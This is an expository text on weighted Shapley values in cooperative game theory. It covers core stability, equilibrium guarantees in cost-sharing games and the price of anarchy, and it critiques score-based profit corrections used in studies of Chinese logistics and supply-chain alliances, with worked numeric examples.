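| Coalition | Dividend | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
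|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 25, 15, 20 | 25.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1, 3 | 24 | 16.00 | – | 8.00 |
| 2, 3 | 31 | – | 20.67 | 10.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −15 | −6.00 | −6.00 | −3.00 |
| Payoff | 100 | 35.00 | 29.67 | 35.33 |

Players 2 and 3 receive 65 between them, but they could earn 66 without player 1. The hours are a good reason for the weights, but they are unrelated to what players 2 and 3 could earn as a pair.

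The division becomes stable if player 3's weight is at least about 0.63 of the others' instead of 0.5. The partners could adopt that weight and then look for a measure of effort that supports it, but the weight would no longer represent hours. It would be more honest to leave the weights at 2:2:1 and move one unit from player 1 to player 2 or player 3 so that both stay in the venture. Everyone could then see how much of the division rewards work and how much reflects an outside option.

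The danger is greater when someone already wants a particular division. In the three-firm venture, B and C might want to split the surplus equally, which would give them 20 each, and could justify this by arguing that A has a capability of 0.57 and that theirs is 1. A might want 60 instead, which a capability of 2.32 would produce. Both divisions are stable, and both sets of weights look precise. But the partners can choose two ratios between their weights, and dividing a fixed total among three players also leaves two payoffs free, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the weights measure anything.

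A second project can provide evidence. Suppose the same three firms start a project in which they would again earn 40, 10 and 10 alone and 90 together, but no pair would earn anything extra. An equal split of the surplus still pays 50, 20 and 20, but it now requires equal weights. The old weights would give A only about 46.6. If B and C still ask for an equal split, they must claim that A's capability has nearly doubled, although A hasn't changed.

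Ertemel's comparisons between positions avoid the problem because they determine the weights before anyone calculates a payoff. Partners can do the same with hours, invested capital or any other measure if they agree on it before they know whom it favours.

Choosing an arrival order for its stability raises the same difficulty. In *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games*, Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026) study almost convex games, in which at least two of the three pairs formed from any three coalitions satisfy the inequality that defines convexity. They prove that every such game has an arrival order that gives a core division. Their method for finding one uses a number of worths roughly proportional to the number of players, although the total number of worths doubles with each new player.

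In one example, a design firm and a manufacturer use incompatible technical standards. Their project would return 1, but without a systems integrator they would also bear coordination costs of 4, for a worth of −3. With the integrator the worth is 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. The Shapley value charges the design firm and the manufacturer 1/6 each and pays the integrator 4/3, so either firm would do better to stay out. If the partners instead join in the order design firm, integrator, manufacturer, and each receives what it adds, the manufacturer receives the whole unit. If the two firms trade places, the design firm receives it. Both divisions are in the core, so the partners cannot use stability to choose between the orders, and few would consider either result fair.

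Less extreme weights also work. If the design firm and the manufacturer each have a weight of 1, any weight up to 2/3 for the integrator gives a core division. Equal weights give the integrator too much because it receives a third of the dividend of 4 that requires all three partners but bears none of the −3. For a division to be in the core, a partner that solves a costly problem can therefore need a lower weight than the partners who have the problem, even if it is the most capable of the three.

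### Testing weights fixed in advance

Convexity guarantees stability for all weights, which is more than partners with one set of weights need. Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values*, give a weaker condition for a particular weight system. Take any coalition T and any smaller coalition S inside it. For each member i of S, compare what i adds to the rest of T with what it adds to the rest of S. The game is weighted average-convex if, for every such S and T,

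Σ wᵢ × [(v(T) − v(T without i)) − (v(S) − v(S without i))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the members of S. In a convex game, none of the terms in square brackets is negative. Here a negative term is allowed if the other members' terms make up for it, with each term counted according to the player's weight. If there are priority classes, only the members of S who belong to the highest class present in T count. With equal weights, this is the average-convexity that Iñarra and Usategui introduced in 1993 and that Sprumont had studied under another name three years earlier.

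Skoda and Venel prove that the weighted value for those weights is then in the core, building up from smaller games to larger ones. They draw the last player to arrive, with chances proportional to the weights, and let the others divide the worth of the game without that player. If the last player is not in S, the members of S already receive at least v(S) from the smaller game. If the last player is a member i of S, the other members receive at least v(S without i), and i receives what it adds to the group of all other players. The total is at least v(S) if i adds at least as much to the full group as it would to S. The condition ensures this on average over the members of S who might come last.

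In their example, the three players together earn 2, players 1 and 2 earn 1.5, players 2 and 3 earn 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. The game is not convex, because player 1 adds 1.5 when joining player 2 but only 1 when joining players 2 and 3. When S consists of players 1 and 2 and T is the full group, player 1's term is −0.5 and player 2's is 0.5, so the condition requires player 2's weight to be at least as large as player 1's. Comparing players 2 and 3 with the full group requires player 3's weight to be at most twice player 2's. All other comparisons hold for any positive weights.

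| Weights | Condition met | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | Yes | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 1:2:3 | Yes | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 8:1:1 | No | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 8:1:8 | No | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | No |

Skoda and Venel use the weights 8:1:1 to show that a division can be stable without meeting the condition. With 8:1:8, players 2 and 3 together receive only 0.90, although they could earn 1 without player 1. Player 1 has the same weight in both cases, but increasing player 3's weight makes player 3 bear more of the three-player coalition's negative dividend, so player 1 bears less.

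For a single venture, it is easier to calculate the payoffs and compare each coalition's total with its worth. With ten partners, this takes 1,022 comparisons, while the condition requires checking 57,002 pairs of coalitions. Unlike the direct check, the condition carries over to every smaller group with the same weights, so if some partners leave, the division among those who remain is also stable. A game cannot satisfy the condition if any merger of separate coalitions loses money. A game that satisfies it for every weight system, including those with priority classes, must be convex.

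*Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2023), a longer paper by the same authors, considers firms that can cooperate only through a network of links. A group that the network does not connect earns the sum of what its connected parts earn. If all players are in one class, the restricted game is sure to keep the property only when each connected part of the network is either a star, with every other firm linked only to a central hub, or fully linked, with a link between every pair of firms. Four firms linked in a ring, for example, do not meet this requirement.

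### When the core is empty

If a game has an empty core, every weighted value gives some group a reason to leave. The 1992 theorem still holds, but there are no core divisions for the weights to produce.

*Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* (Abe and Nakada, 2021) starts from a general test for an empty core that Olga Bondareva and Shapley found in the 1960s. In this test, the players divide their time among coalitions smaller than the full group. Each player works full time in total, and a coalition active for half the time earns half its worth. The core is nonempty exactly when no such division of time earns more than the full group. Suppose four firms can earn 90 together, any three can earn 70, and smaller groups earn nothing. If each of the four trios works a third of the time, every firm is fully occupied. The trios earn 4 × 70/3, or about 93.3, which is more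 than 90, so the core is empty.

With equal weights, each firm receives 22.5. Any three firms together receive 67.5 and could gain 2.5 by leaving the fourth. If one firm has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, the heavier firm receives 31 and the others about 19.7 each. The three lighter firms together receive 59 and could gain 11 by leaving.

A contract could keep the venture together by charging a fee to any group that leaves, with the shares still based on the original worths. The fee would have to be at least 2.5 under equal weights and 11 under weights of 1:1:1:3. The lighter firms may be unwilling to sign a contract with a fee of 11, even if there are good reasons for the heavier firm's weight.

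## Weighted shares when participants choose their own actions, 2001 to 2016

The core describes stability against groups that leave together. Stability can also be defined for participants who each decide alone which project to join or which resource to use, knowing how they will share the profits or costs. Their choices form a pure Nash equilibrium if no participant can gain by being the only one to change its choice. An equilibrium can therefore last even when two participants would both do better by moving together.

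### Bidding for the right to propose

Players might arrive at the Shapley value by bargaining, as an equilibrium outcome. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) described a procedure that leads to this outcome and chooses each proposer at random. *Bidding for the Surplus* (Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 1999; journal version 2001) replaced the random choice with an auction, in a four-step procedure.

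1. Each player names a bid to every other player. A player's net bid is the total it offers minus the total the others offer it.
2. The player with the highest net bid pays its bids and becomes the proposer. Chance settles ties.
3. The proposer offers each of the others a payment for their cooperation.
4. If everyone accepts, the proposer makes the payments and keeps the worth of the full group. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with its stand-alone worth, and the rest start again without it.

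The procedure works in zero-monotonic games, in which a player adds at least its stand-alone worth to any coalition it joins. In other games, a proposer might prefer to have its offer refused.

In the weighted version, the players multiply each bid by the bidder's weight when they calculate the net bids, but the winner still pays only the unweighted bid. Suppose C wins in the three-firm venture with weights of 1:1:3. If A or B refuses C's offer, those two bargain without C and get 46 and 16. C therefore offers them these amounts and keeps 28 of the 90. By the same reasoning, A would keep 70 if it won, and B would keep 28 if it won, before paying their bids.

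| Winner | Left after its offers | Bid to A | Bid to B | Bid to C | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | – | 7.2 | 12.6 | 50.2 |
| B | 28 | 7.2 | – | 3.6 | 17.2 |
| C | 28 | 4.2 | 1.2 | – | 22.6 |

Each bid equals what the recipient would lose if the bidder left the venture. C's bids total 5.4 but count as 16.2, which is also the total that A and B bid to C. All three weighted net bids are therefore zero, and the winner is chosen at random. Each firm receives the same amount whoever wins. If A wins, for example, C receives an offer of 10 and a bid of 12.6, which again makes 22.6. C could ensure that it won by bidding more, but it would then keep less. If it bid less, another firm would win and C would still receive 22.6.

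Drawing the proposer by lot, with chances proportional to the weights, would give the same average payoffs, but C would receive 10, 19 or 28, depending on the draw. With bids, each firm receives its weighted value whichever firm wins.

*Bidding for the surplus*, as published in 2001, also adapts the procedure to games that are not zero-monotonic, where the players may do better in separate groups. In *Implementation of weighted values in hierarchical and horizontal cooperation structures*, Kamijo (2008) designed a related procedure for players who already belong to groups.

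These procedures show how partners could reach a weighted division, but they don't justify the weights. The partners must agree beforehand that C's bids count three times. The rules also prevent groups from leaving. In Owen's game, players 1 and 2 would rather leave together, but only a proposer whose offer fails can leave. With weights of 1:1:3, player 3's equilibrium bids are negative, so if it wins the bidding, the other two must pay it 0.9 each.

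### Two firms and two projects

Partners can also fix the sharing rule first and then let each firm decide what to work on. Suppose firms F and G each assign their engineers to either a new product or an established one. A firm working alone earns 5 on the new product or 9 on the established one. If both work on the new product, they earn 20 together, so their joint dividend is 10. If both work on the established product, they compete for the same customers and earn only 8 together, so their joint dividend is −10.

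The table gives the payoffs of F and G, in that order, under three sets of weights.

| F's choice | G's choice | Total | Weights 1:1 | Weights 4:1 | 4:1 on the new product, 1:4 on the established one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 20 | 10, 10 | 13, 7 | 13, 7 |
| New | Established | 14 | 5, 9 | 5, 9 | 5, 9 |
| Established | New | 14 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 |
| Established | Established | 8 | 4, 4 | 1, 7 | 7, 1 |

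With equal weights, the only equilibrium is for both firms to work on the new product, which also yields the highest total profit. With weights of 4:1, G would receive 7 from working on the new product with F, but it can earn 9 alone on the established one. The only equilibrium is then for F to work on the new product and G on the established one. The total falls from 20 to 14, and F's payoff falls from 10 to 5.

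F's extra weight backfires for a different reason than in Owen's game. It would have raised F's payoff if G had stayed, but G left for a better option. G stays as long as it receives at least two fifths of the dividend of 10, so F could safely have a weight of up to 1.5. At that weight F receives 11 and the total is still 20.

The last column leaves the firms without an equilibrium, although it might seem reasonable if F leads the work on the new product and G leads the work on the established one. If both work on the new product, G moves to the established one to earn 9 instead of 7. F follows to earn 7 instead of 5. G then returns to the new product to earn 5 instead of 1, and F follows again to earn 13 instead of 9, so both are back on the new product.

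### Why the weights must be the same everywhere

Such a cycle is impossible if both projects use the same set of weights. This follows from the weighted potential of Hart and Mas-Colell, under which a firm's payoff is its weight times the fall in a project's potential when the firm leaves. When a firm moves between projects, its payoff therefore changes by its weight times the change in the sum of the two potentials, so every profitable move raises the sum. There are only four combinations of choices, so the moves must end.

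With weights of 4:1, the sum is 8.25 when both firms work on the new product, 10.25 when only F does, 7.25 when only G does, and 9.25 when neither does. The firms therefore end up with F on the new product and G on the established one, where the sum is 10.25. The argument works for any number of players and projects, but guarantees only that the potential stops rising. Another choice of projects can give a higher total profit, as it does in this example.

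The converse is harder to prove. In *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*, Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant (2010) considered users who choose paths through a network and share the cost of each link. Earlier researchers had mostly taken the sharing rule as given (*Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games*, 2020), but Chen and colleagues asked which rule a designer should choose. They identified all the rules that always lead to an equilibrium. Of these, only the weighted Shapley values, including those with priority classes, recover exactly the cost of each link. Jason Marden and Adam Wierman later proved the same for sharing revenue.

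Both proofs relied on a particular worst-case cost or revenue function, so a designer who knew that this function would never arise might still have found other rules. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) ruled out this possibility in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing*. In their model, players choose one or more resources, and the users of each resource share its profit or cost. A player's share depends only on who else uses that resource, and resources with identical worths have identical sharing rules.

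Their theorem applies to any fixed list of worth functions that the resources may have, and to any rule that distributes exactly the worth of each resource. Such a rule guarantees an equilibrium in every game built from these resources if and only if it is a weighted value with the same weight system for all resources.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove this by constructing, for each way a rule can fail, a game without an equilibrium. They first show that players who add nothing must receive nothing and must not affect the others' shares. Next, the rule must split each dividend into nonnegative shares. The ratio between two players' shares must also be the same in every coalition that produces a dividend and includes both. Finally, ratios from different coalitions must together satisfy the product rule that Ertemel later applied to an evaluator's judgements. Kalai and Samet's fixed ratios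 therefore follow from the need for an equilibrium, without any assumption about fairness.

The theorem implies that splitting each resource's whole profit equally, rather than splitting its dividends, does not always lead to an equilibrium. An equal split does lead to one if the profit depends only on the number of users, because it then matches the Shapley value. Splitting the whole profit in proportion to weights may not lead to an equilibrium even then.

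The choice of rules is slightly wider if payments need not equal the profit. One such rule pays each player the amount its presence adds to the profit from its resource. The best combination of choices is always an equilibrium under this rule. F and G would receive 15 each for working together on the new product, but they earn only 20 in total, so somebody else must supply the other 10. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that even these rules are weighted values, calculated from the total paid out instead of the profit. Here, each firm receives its Shapley value in a game where each earns 5 alone and the two earn 30 together.

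The theorem requires an equilibrium in every game that the resources allow, whatever options the players have, so it is less restrictive for partners with a few known projects. Marden and Wierman found a different rule that works in some games where each player can choose only one resource. Partners who want separate weights for separate projects can list their options, as in the table for F and G, and check whether an equilibrium exists.

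### The effect on total cost

Many weight systems guarantee an equilibrium, so a designer can choose the one with the best results. But Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a result of Marden and Wierman that limits what this choice can achieve when each player adds less to the profit as the group grows. For any positive weights, equal or not, there is a game of this kind whose best equilibrium earns only half the possible total.

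Chen and colleagues proved that splitting the cost of each link equally among its users is optimal in directed networks, where links run one way. In undirected networks, where links run both ways, simple priority rules are essentially optimal. Under such a rule, the user who comes first in a fixed ranking pays for the whole link, and the others use it free.

Priority can help when two users need to connect the same two points and can use a link that costs 3 or one that costs 2. If both use the more expensive link and split its cost, each pays 1.5. Neither will switch alone, because the cheaper link would then cost that user 2. Under a priority rule, the user who pays for everything chooses the cheaper link and the other follows. The same example would work with one-way links, but the theorem compares rules by their results in the worst network, and by that standard no rule improves on equal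 shares in directed networks. The best equilibrium can be much better than the worst. Chen and Roughgarden (2007), in *Network Design with Weighted Players*, credit Anshelevich and colleagues with showing that when all users are identical, the cost of the best equilibrium under equal shares exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

The cost per user of a link with a fixed cost falls as more people use it, whereas each additional user of a crowded road or busy port raises costs for the rest. Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden (2016), in *Optimal Cost-Sharing in General Resource Selection Games*, studied the second kind of cost and gave one example in which unequal treatment helps and another in which it hurts.

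In the first, two users with loads of 1 and 2 choose between two resources. One costs the square of its total load, and the other costs 3 per unit. If both choose the first resource, it costs 9, and with equal weights they pay 3 and 6. Each would pay the same on the second resource, so neither has a reason to move. Under a rule that always places the smaller user first, the smaller user pays 1 and the larger pays 8. The larger user then moves to the second resource and pays 6, which brings the total cost down to 7, the minimum.

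In the second example, the smaller user must choose resource b or c, and the larger must choose a or b. Resource a costs the square of its load, and the other two cost half the square. The best arrangement puts the larger user on b and the smaller on c and costs 2.5 in total. With equal weights, this is the only equilibrium. If the smaller user has priority, there is also another equilibrium, with the smaller user on b and the larger on a, which costs 4.5 in total. The larger user pays 4 on a and would also pay 4 if it joined b, because it would bear the whole increase in cost there.

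Since no rule is best in every game, Gkatzelis and colleagues compare rules by their price of anarchy. This is the highest ratio, over all games of a given type, of the total cost in an equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. They first set each user's weight to its load raised to a power. A power of zero gives equal weights. With a positive power, larger users tend to arrive later, when added load raises the cost more, so they pay more.

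| Highest power in the cost functions | Equal weights | Weights that rise with load | Weights that fall with load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | At least 4 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 56.9 | At least 27 |

Even a tiny positive power produces the figures in the third column. If the loads are unequal enough, the larger user almost always comes last and bears nearly all of the extra cost it causes. This can keep it on an expensive resource, as in the second example. The third-column figures are also upper limits, because no weights can do worse.

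The main theorem covers many cost functions besides powers of the load. Weights may depend on who the users are and vary continuously with their loads. Costs must be zero at zero load and rise with the load at a rate that never falls. The set of possible cost functions must also include every rescaled version of its members. Under these conditions, no rule that recovers exactly the cost, guarantees an equilibrium and depends only on a resource's own users has a lower price of anarchy than equal weights.

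A designer who must set one rule for unknown users therefore has a good reason to choose equal weights when congestion is the main problem. Unequal weights would still guarantee an equilibrium, but the total cost at the worst equilibrium could be more than twice as high as under equal weights. These figures describe the worst games, so they do not show how much weighting would raise the total cost in a typical one. In *Existence and Efficiency of Equilibria for Cost-Sharing in Generalized Weighted Congestion Games*, Gairing, Kollias and Kotsialou (2020) found that a slight deviation from the Shapley value can make the worst-case guarantee for the best equilibrium as poor as the guarantee for the worst one.

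If the designer drops the guarantee of an equilibrium, users can pay in proportion to their loads. For polynomial costs, this rule has essentially the best possible price of anarchy among rules that recover the exact cost of each resource, provided the measure also covers outcomes in which users choose at random. Charging each user the full extra cost it causes guarantees an equilibrium but collects more than the resources cost. Gkatzelis and colleagues report that its price of anarchy is worse than that of any weighted value.

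## Correction factors for capability, risk and effort in business alliances, 2005 to 2026

Researchers who study business alliances often correct the finished Shapley payoffs instead of weighting the dividends. *The Common Warehouse Model and Profit Distribution of the Express Industry* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2021) reviews a series of these corrections, mostly for delivery and logistics alliances in China. The earliest, in a 2005 thesis by Yang, adjusts the payoffs for the risk that cooperation might fail. Later researchers added corrections for the cost of personalised service, when a firm joined, trust in its brand and its loyalty to the alliance. In a 2016 scheme, managers sent by the member firms rated the contributions, so their employers stood to gain from the scores.

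### From ratings to payoffs

The researchers first rate each firm on several factors and combine the ratings into a capability score. The scores of all the firms add up to one, so in an alliance of n firms the average score is 1/n. If φᵢ is the Shapley payoff of firm i and sᵢ is its score, its corrected payoff is

φᵢ + v(N) × (sᵢ − 1/n).

A firm with an average score keeps its Shapley payoff. A firm that scores 0.1 above the average receives an extra tenth of the total profit, which comes out of the shares of firms that score below the average.

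The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is one of two common methods for producing the scores. Experts compare the factors two at a time, and AHP converts their comparisons into weights. If they consider investment twice as important as innovation, and innovation 1.5 times as important as risk, then investment should be 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as important as risk. The weights are then 6/11 for investment, 3/11 for innovation and 2/11 for risk. Ertemel applies the same product rule to comparisons between players. Experts rarely answer this consistently, and when they don't, AHP calculates compromise weights. *Profit Allocation in Fuzzy Cooperative Games in Manufacturing and Logistics Industry* uses a version of AHP to weight risk, effort, innovation and investment in an alliance whose profit is uncertain.

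The other method, TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution), compares each firm with two imaginary ones. The ideal firm has the best rating found in the alliance on every factor, and its opposite has the worst. If a firm's distance from the ideal is d⁺ and its distance from the opposite is d⁻, its closeness to the ideal is d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻). Each firm's score is its closeness divided by the total for all firms.

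TOPSIS can turn small differences in ratings into large differences in scores. Suppose experts rate three firms 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 on every factor. The first firm is the worst on every factor and the third is the best, so the three closeness values are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the scores are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The correction then moves a third of the alliance's total profit from the first firm to the third.

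### An express-delivery alliance

Wang and colleagues' example has three delivery firms that could share warehouses and vans. Operating separately costs them 170,000, 250,000 and 300,000 yuan. Cooperation would save a total of 220,000 yuan for firms 1 and 2, 200,000 for firms 1 and 3, 270,000 for firms 2 and 3, and 400,000 for all three together. The Shapley value divides the 400,000 yuan into about 113,300 for firm 1, 148,300 for firm 2 and 138,300 for firm 3.

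The correction uses three factors: investment, risk and innovation. Firm 1 supplies 10 per cent of the investment and 50 per cent of the innovation, firm 2 supplies 40 per cent of each, and firm 3 supplies 50 per cent of the investment and 10 per cent of the innovation. Wang and colleagues describe how to weight the factors with AHP, but they had no expert ratings, so they calculated the payoffs for every possible set of weights and plotted the results.

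Wang and colleagues consider the method successful because firm 1 receives less as the weight on investment increases and more as the weight on innovation increases. The formula guarantees this result because it adds more money for a higher score, so the plots confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence that the payoffs are fair. Wang and colleagues also do not check whether two firms could do better without the third, although the coalition worths are enough to do so.

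| Factors that count | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firms that could do better as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 113,300 | 148,300 | 138,300 | None |
| Investment only | 20,000 | 175,000 | 205,000 | 1 and 2 |
| Investment and innovation equally | 100,000 | 175,000 | 125,000 | None |
| Innovation only | 180,000 | 175,000 | 45,000 | 2 and 3 |

If only investment counts, firms 1 and 2 together receive 195,000 yuan but could save 220,000 without firm 3. If only innovation counts, firms 2 and 3 together receive 220,000 yuan but could save 270,000 without firm 1. When the partners use only these two factors, the division is stable if the weight on investment is between about 0.31 and 0.84. Experts who had not seen the worths could easily choose a weight outside this range.

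The third factor, risk, hardly affects the payoffs in the example. Most of a firm's risk rating is a constant of 0.7 shared by every firm, and the rest depends on its investment and innovation, so the three ratings fall between 0.77 and 0.79. Even if risk were the only factor, no firm's payoff would change by more than about 2,000 yuan.

### Farmers, a cooperative and a retailer

*Considering the Sustainable Benefit Distribution in Agricultural Supply Chains from Sales Efforts* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies TOPSIS to a supply chain in which farmers sell to a cooperative, which sells to a retailer. When each party sets its own price, their profits total about 29,449 yuan. If they set the retail price together, they can charge less, sell four times as much and earn 67,312 yuan.

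Experts helped set the weights of the four factors, which are 0.27 for risk, 0.24 for effort, 0.23 for investment and 0.26 for access to information. The parties' ratings on these factors are assumptions.

| | Farmers | Cooperative | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Effort | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Investment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Access to information | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Closeness to the ideal | 0.535 | 0.456 | 0.406 |
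| Score | 0.383 | 0.327 | 0.291 |
| Profit without cooperation (yuan) | 16,828 | 8,414 | 4,207 |
| Shapley payoff (yuan) | 29,449 | 23,139 | 14,725 |
| Corrected payoff (yuan) | 32,774 | 22,681 | 11,857 |

Chen, Guo and colleagues' closeness values appear to contain an error. Their description of TOPSIS begins by putting all the factors on a common scale, but their published values can be reproduced only by skipping this step. If the step is included, the cooperative comes closest to the ideal, and the payoffs are about 29,930, 24,710 and 12,670 yuan. The cooperative then gains about 1,570 yuan from the correction instead of losing about 460.

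Chen, Guo and colleagues call the corrected division more stable because all three parties earn more than they would without cooperation. The ordinary Shapley value also gives all three more than they would earn without cooperation. Chen, Guo and colleagues did not compare the payoffs with what two parties could earn together. Their pricing model implies that the farmers and the cooperative could earn 33,656 yuan as a pair, the farmers and the retailer 21,035, and the cooperative and the retailer 16,828. The corrected division gives each pair more than these amounts, so it is in the core.

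The alliance faces another threat in the model, because the farmers' 16,828 assumes that the cooperative and the retailer also separate when the farmers leave. If those two stayed together and the farmers still set their price first, the farmers would earn 33,656, which is more than they receive under either division. Chen, Guo and colleagues' definition of stability requires that no party could earn more by leaving alone, so whether their alliance meets it depends on whether the cooperative and the retailer stay together.

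The correction also takes 2,868 yuan from the retailer, which provides the sales effort that the study is meant to encourage. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore add a second rule for dividing the extra profit from this effort. The farmers and the cooperative share in this profit only in proportion to the growth in sales, and the retailer keeps the rest. At the best level of effort, the retailer's part of the extra profit rises from 442.5 to 1,487.3 yuan. Its total payoff is then about 12,900 yuan, well below the 14,725 yuan it would have received without the correction.

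In a third example, Ru's *Research on the Profit Distribution Model of the Rail-Road Intermodal Transport Alliance* avoids one weakness of TOPSIS by measuring each firm's distance from fixed ratings of 0 and 1, so small differences between firms remain small. An operator, a road haulier and a railway would earn 10, 25 and 50 thousand dollars separately and 140 thousand together. The correction changes their payoffs from 25.83, 45.83 and 68.33 to 18.41, 47.73 and 73.86. Ru compares the corrected payoffs only with the separate profits, but they are also in the core, since the pairs could earn 55, 75 and 100. They would fall outside the core if the railway's score were above about 0.45 instead of 0.37. Ru also kept only the five expert questionnaires with the most similar scores, which makes the ratings look more certain than they are.

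### The same scores in the three-firm venture

Suppose the partners in the three-firm venture agree on scores of 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. These scores are in the same 1:1:3 ratio as the earlier weights, so the results of the methods are easy to compare.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Firms that could do better by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 54.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 90.0 | None |
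| Weighted Shapley value | 50.2 | 17.2 | 22.6 | 90.0 | None |
| Additive correction | 42.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 90.0 | B alone; A and B |
| Payoffs times scores, rescaled to 90 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 38.6 | 90.0 | A alone; A and B |
| Payoffs times three times the scores | 32.4 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 75.6 | A alone; A and B; all three |
| Stand-alone worths, surplus split by score | 46.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 90.0 | None |

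The additive correction, the formula from the three alliance studies, takes 12 each from A and B and gives the 24 to C. B ends up with 6, although it could earn 10 alone, and A and B together receive 48, although they could earn 62 as a pair. The correction moves 24, when cooperation adds only 30, because the formula multiplies the difference in scores by the whole 90, including the 60 that the firms could earn separately.

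The formula does not guarantee a stable result. For the result to be stable, B and C must each score between about 0.24 and 0.44, and A between about 0.18 and 0.51. The results in the studies by Ru and by Chen, Guo and colleagues are stable because the alliances' scores are close to a third and their gains from cooperation are large.

The formula also lets one firm profit from another's unrelated business. Suppose A owns a second business that earns 90 without any help, and the partners include this profit in the accounts. The Shapley value and every weighted value would give the extra 90 to A. The additive corrections, however, double because the total rises from 90 to 180. A then receives 120, B −6 and C 66. Including A's separate profit gives C 24 more, though C contributes nothing to that business, and leaves B owing 6.

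Multiplying the Shapley payoffs by the scores keeps a null player's payoff at zero and pays B and C, who are symmetric, in the ratio of their scores. The products add up to only 25.2, so they must be rescaled. After rescaling, A receives 38.6, less than the 40 it would earn alone.

Rescaling breaks additivity. If the firms first divide the 60 they would earn separately and then the 30 they gain by cooperating, A receives 30 from the first part and about 9.1 from the second, or 39.1 in total instead of 38.6. A more serious problem is that the rule takes 10 of the 40 A would earn alone when it divides the first part, even though that part includes no gains from cooperation.

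Partners might skip the rescaling and multiply each payoff by three times the firm's score, so that a firm with an average score keeps its Shapley payoff. This restores additivity but distributes only 75.6 of the 90. If A rather than C had the score of 0.6, the payments would total 118.8, more than the venture earns. Partners have to choose between the two versions because, as the earlier results on symmetric players imply, no rule can pay such players in proportion to unequal scores and also satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition.

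The last rule in the table gives each firm its stand-alone worth and splits the remaining 30 by score. Takumi Kongo studied such rules in 2019 as weighted surplus division values. No single firm can lose by joining, whatever the scores, but a pair of firms can. C receives 28, the most that any core division allows it. With scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, C would receive 34, leaving A and B with 56 between them, less than the 62 they could earn without C. The rule is stable in this venture only if neither B nor C scores more than 0.6. The weighted Shapley value is stable here whatever the weights, because the venture is convex.

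All of these rules are designed to treat symmetric players unequally when their scores differ. The rules differ in which conditions they give up besides equal treatment.

| Rule | Efficiency | Additivity | A null player receives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Additive correction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payoffs times scores, rescaled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payoffs times scores, not rescaled | No | Yes | Yes |
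| Surplus split by score | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries for additivity assume that the scores stay the same in every game. If experts rate the firms separately for each project, settling two projects together can give different payoffs from settling them one at a time, even under the additive correction.

### Mixing contributions with scores

Partners may have good reasons to give up the null-player condition. Wang and colleagues point out that research is expensive and may take years to pay off, so this year's profit may not reflect a firm's work on innovation. A firm that spends the year on a failed project may add nothing to any coalition, and a weighted Shapley value would then pay it nothing, whatever its weight. A rule meant to reward effort or risk regardless of results must sometimes pay a null player.

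In *The weighted-egalitarian Shapley values*, Abe and Nakada propose a rule that does this in a controlled way. They use the Shapley value for a fraction δ of the profit and divide the rest by weight, so player i receives

δφᵢ + (1 − δ)wᵢv(N),

where the weights are not negative and add up to one. With the scores as weights and δ = 0.9, the venture pays A 50.4, B 18 and C 21.6. Half and half would give 36, 18 and 36, and A would leave. The payoffs are in the core as long as δ is at least about 0.72.

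For games with three or more players, Abe and Nakada prove that these mixtures are the only rules that satisfy five conditions. First, the rule must be efficient. Second, everyone must receive nothing in a game where every coalition is worth zero. Third, the ratio between the payoffs of null players must be the same in every game. Fourth, if two players are symmetric in two games with the same total profit, their payoffs must change by the same amount from one game to the other. Fifth, the rule must satisfy a weak form of monotonicity: a player's payoff must not fall if neither the total profit nor any of the player's contributions falls.

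The additive correction fails this last condition. When A's unrelated business entered the accounts, the total rose and B's contributions stayed the same, but B's payoff fell from 6 to −6. The correction keeps the full Shapley payoff, adds a share based on scores and subtracts an equal per-partner share of the profit. A mixture scales down the Shapley payoff before adding the score-based share, so it needs no subtraction. Abe and Nakada's theorem therefore supports the mixture, but not the similar additive rule used in the alliance studies. Researchers could switch to the mixture without collecting new data, although they would have to choose δ.

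*On weighted-egalitarian values for cooperative games* (Zou, van den Brink and Funaki, 2024) studies similarly named rules that do not use the Shapley value. They divide one part of the profit by weight and the rest equally. In the venture, dividing half by score and half equally would give A 24, B 24 and C 42, although A could earn 40 alone. One characterization in the paper requires that, of two symmetric players, the one with more weight never receives less of a profit. This rules out the effect Owen found, but the payoffs depend only on the weights and the total profit. The rules better suit partners who have already decided that individual contributions should not affect pay.

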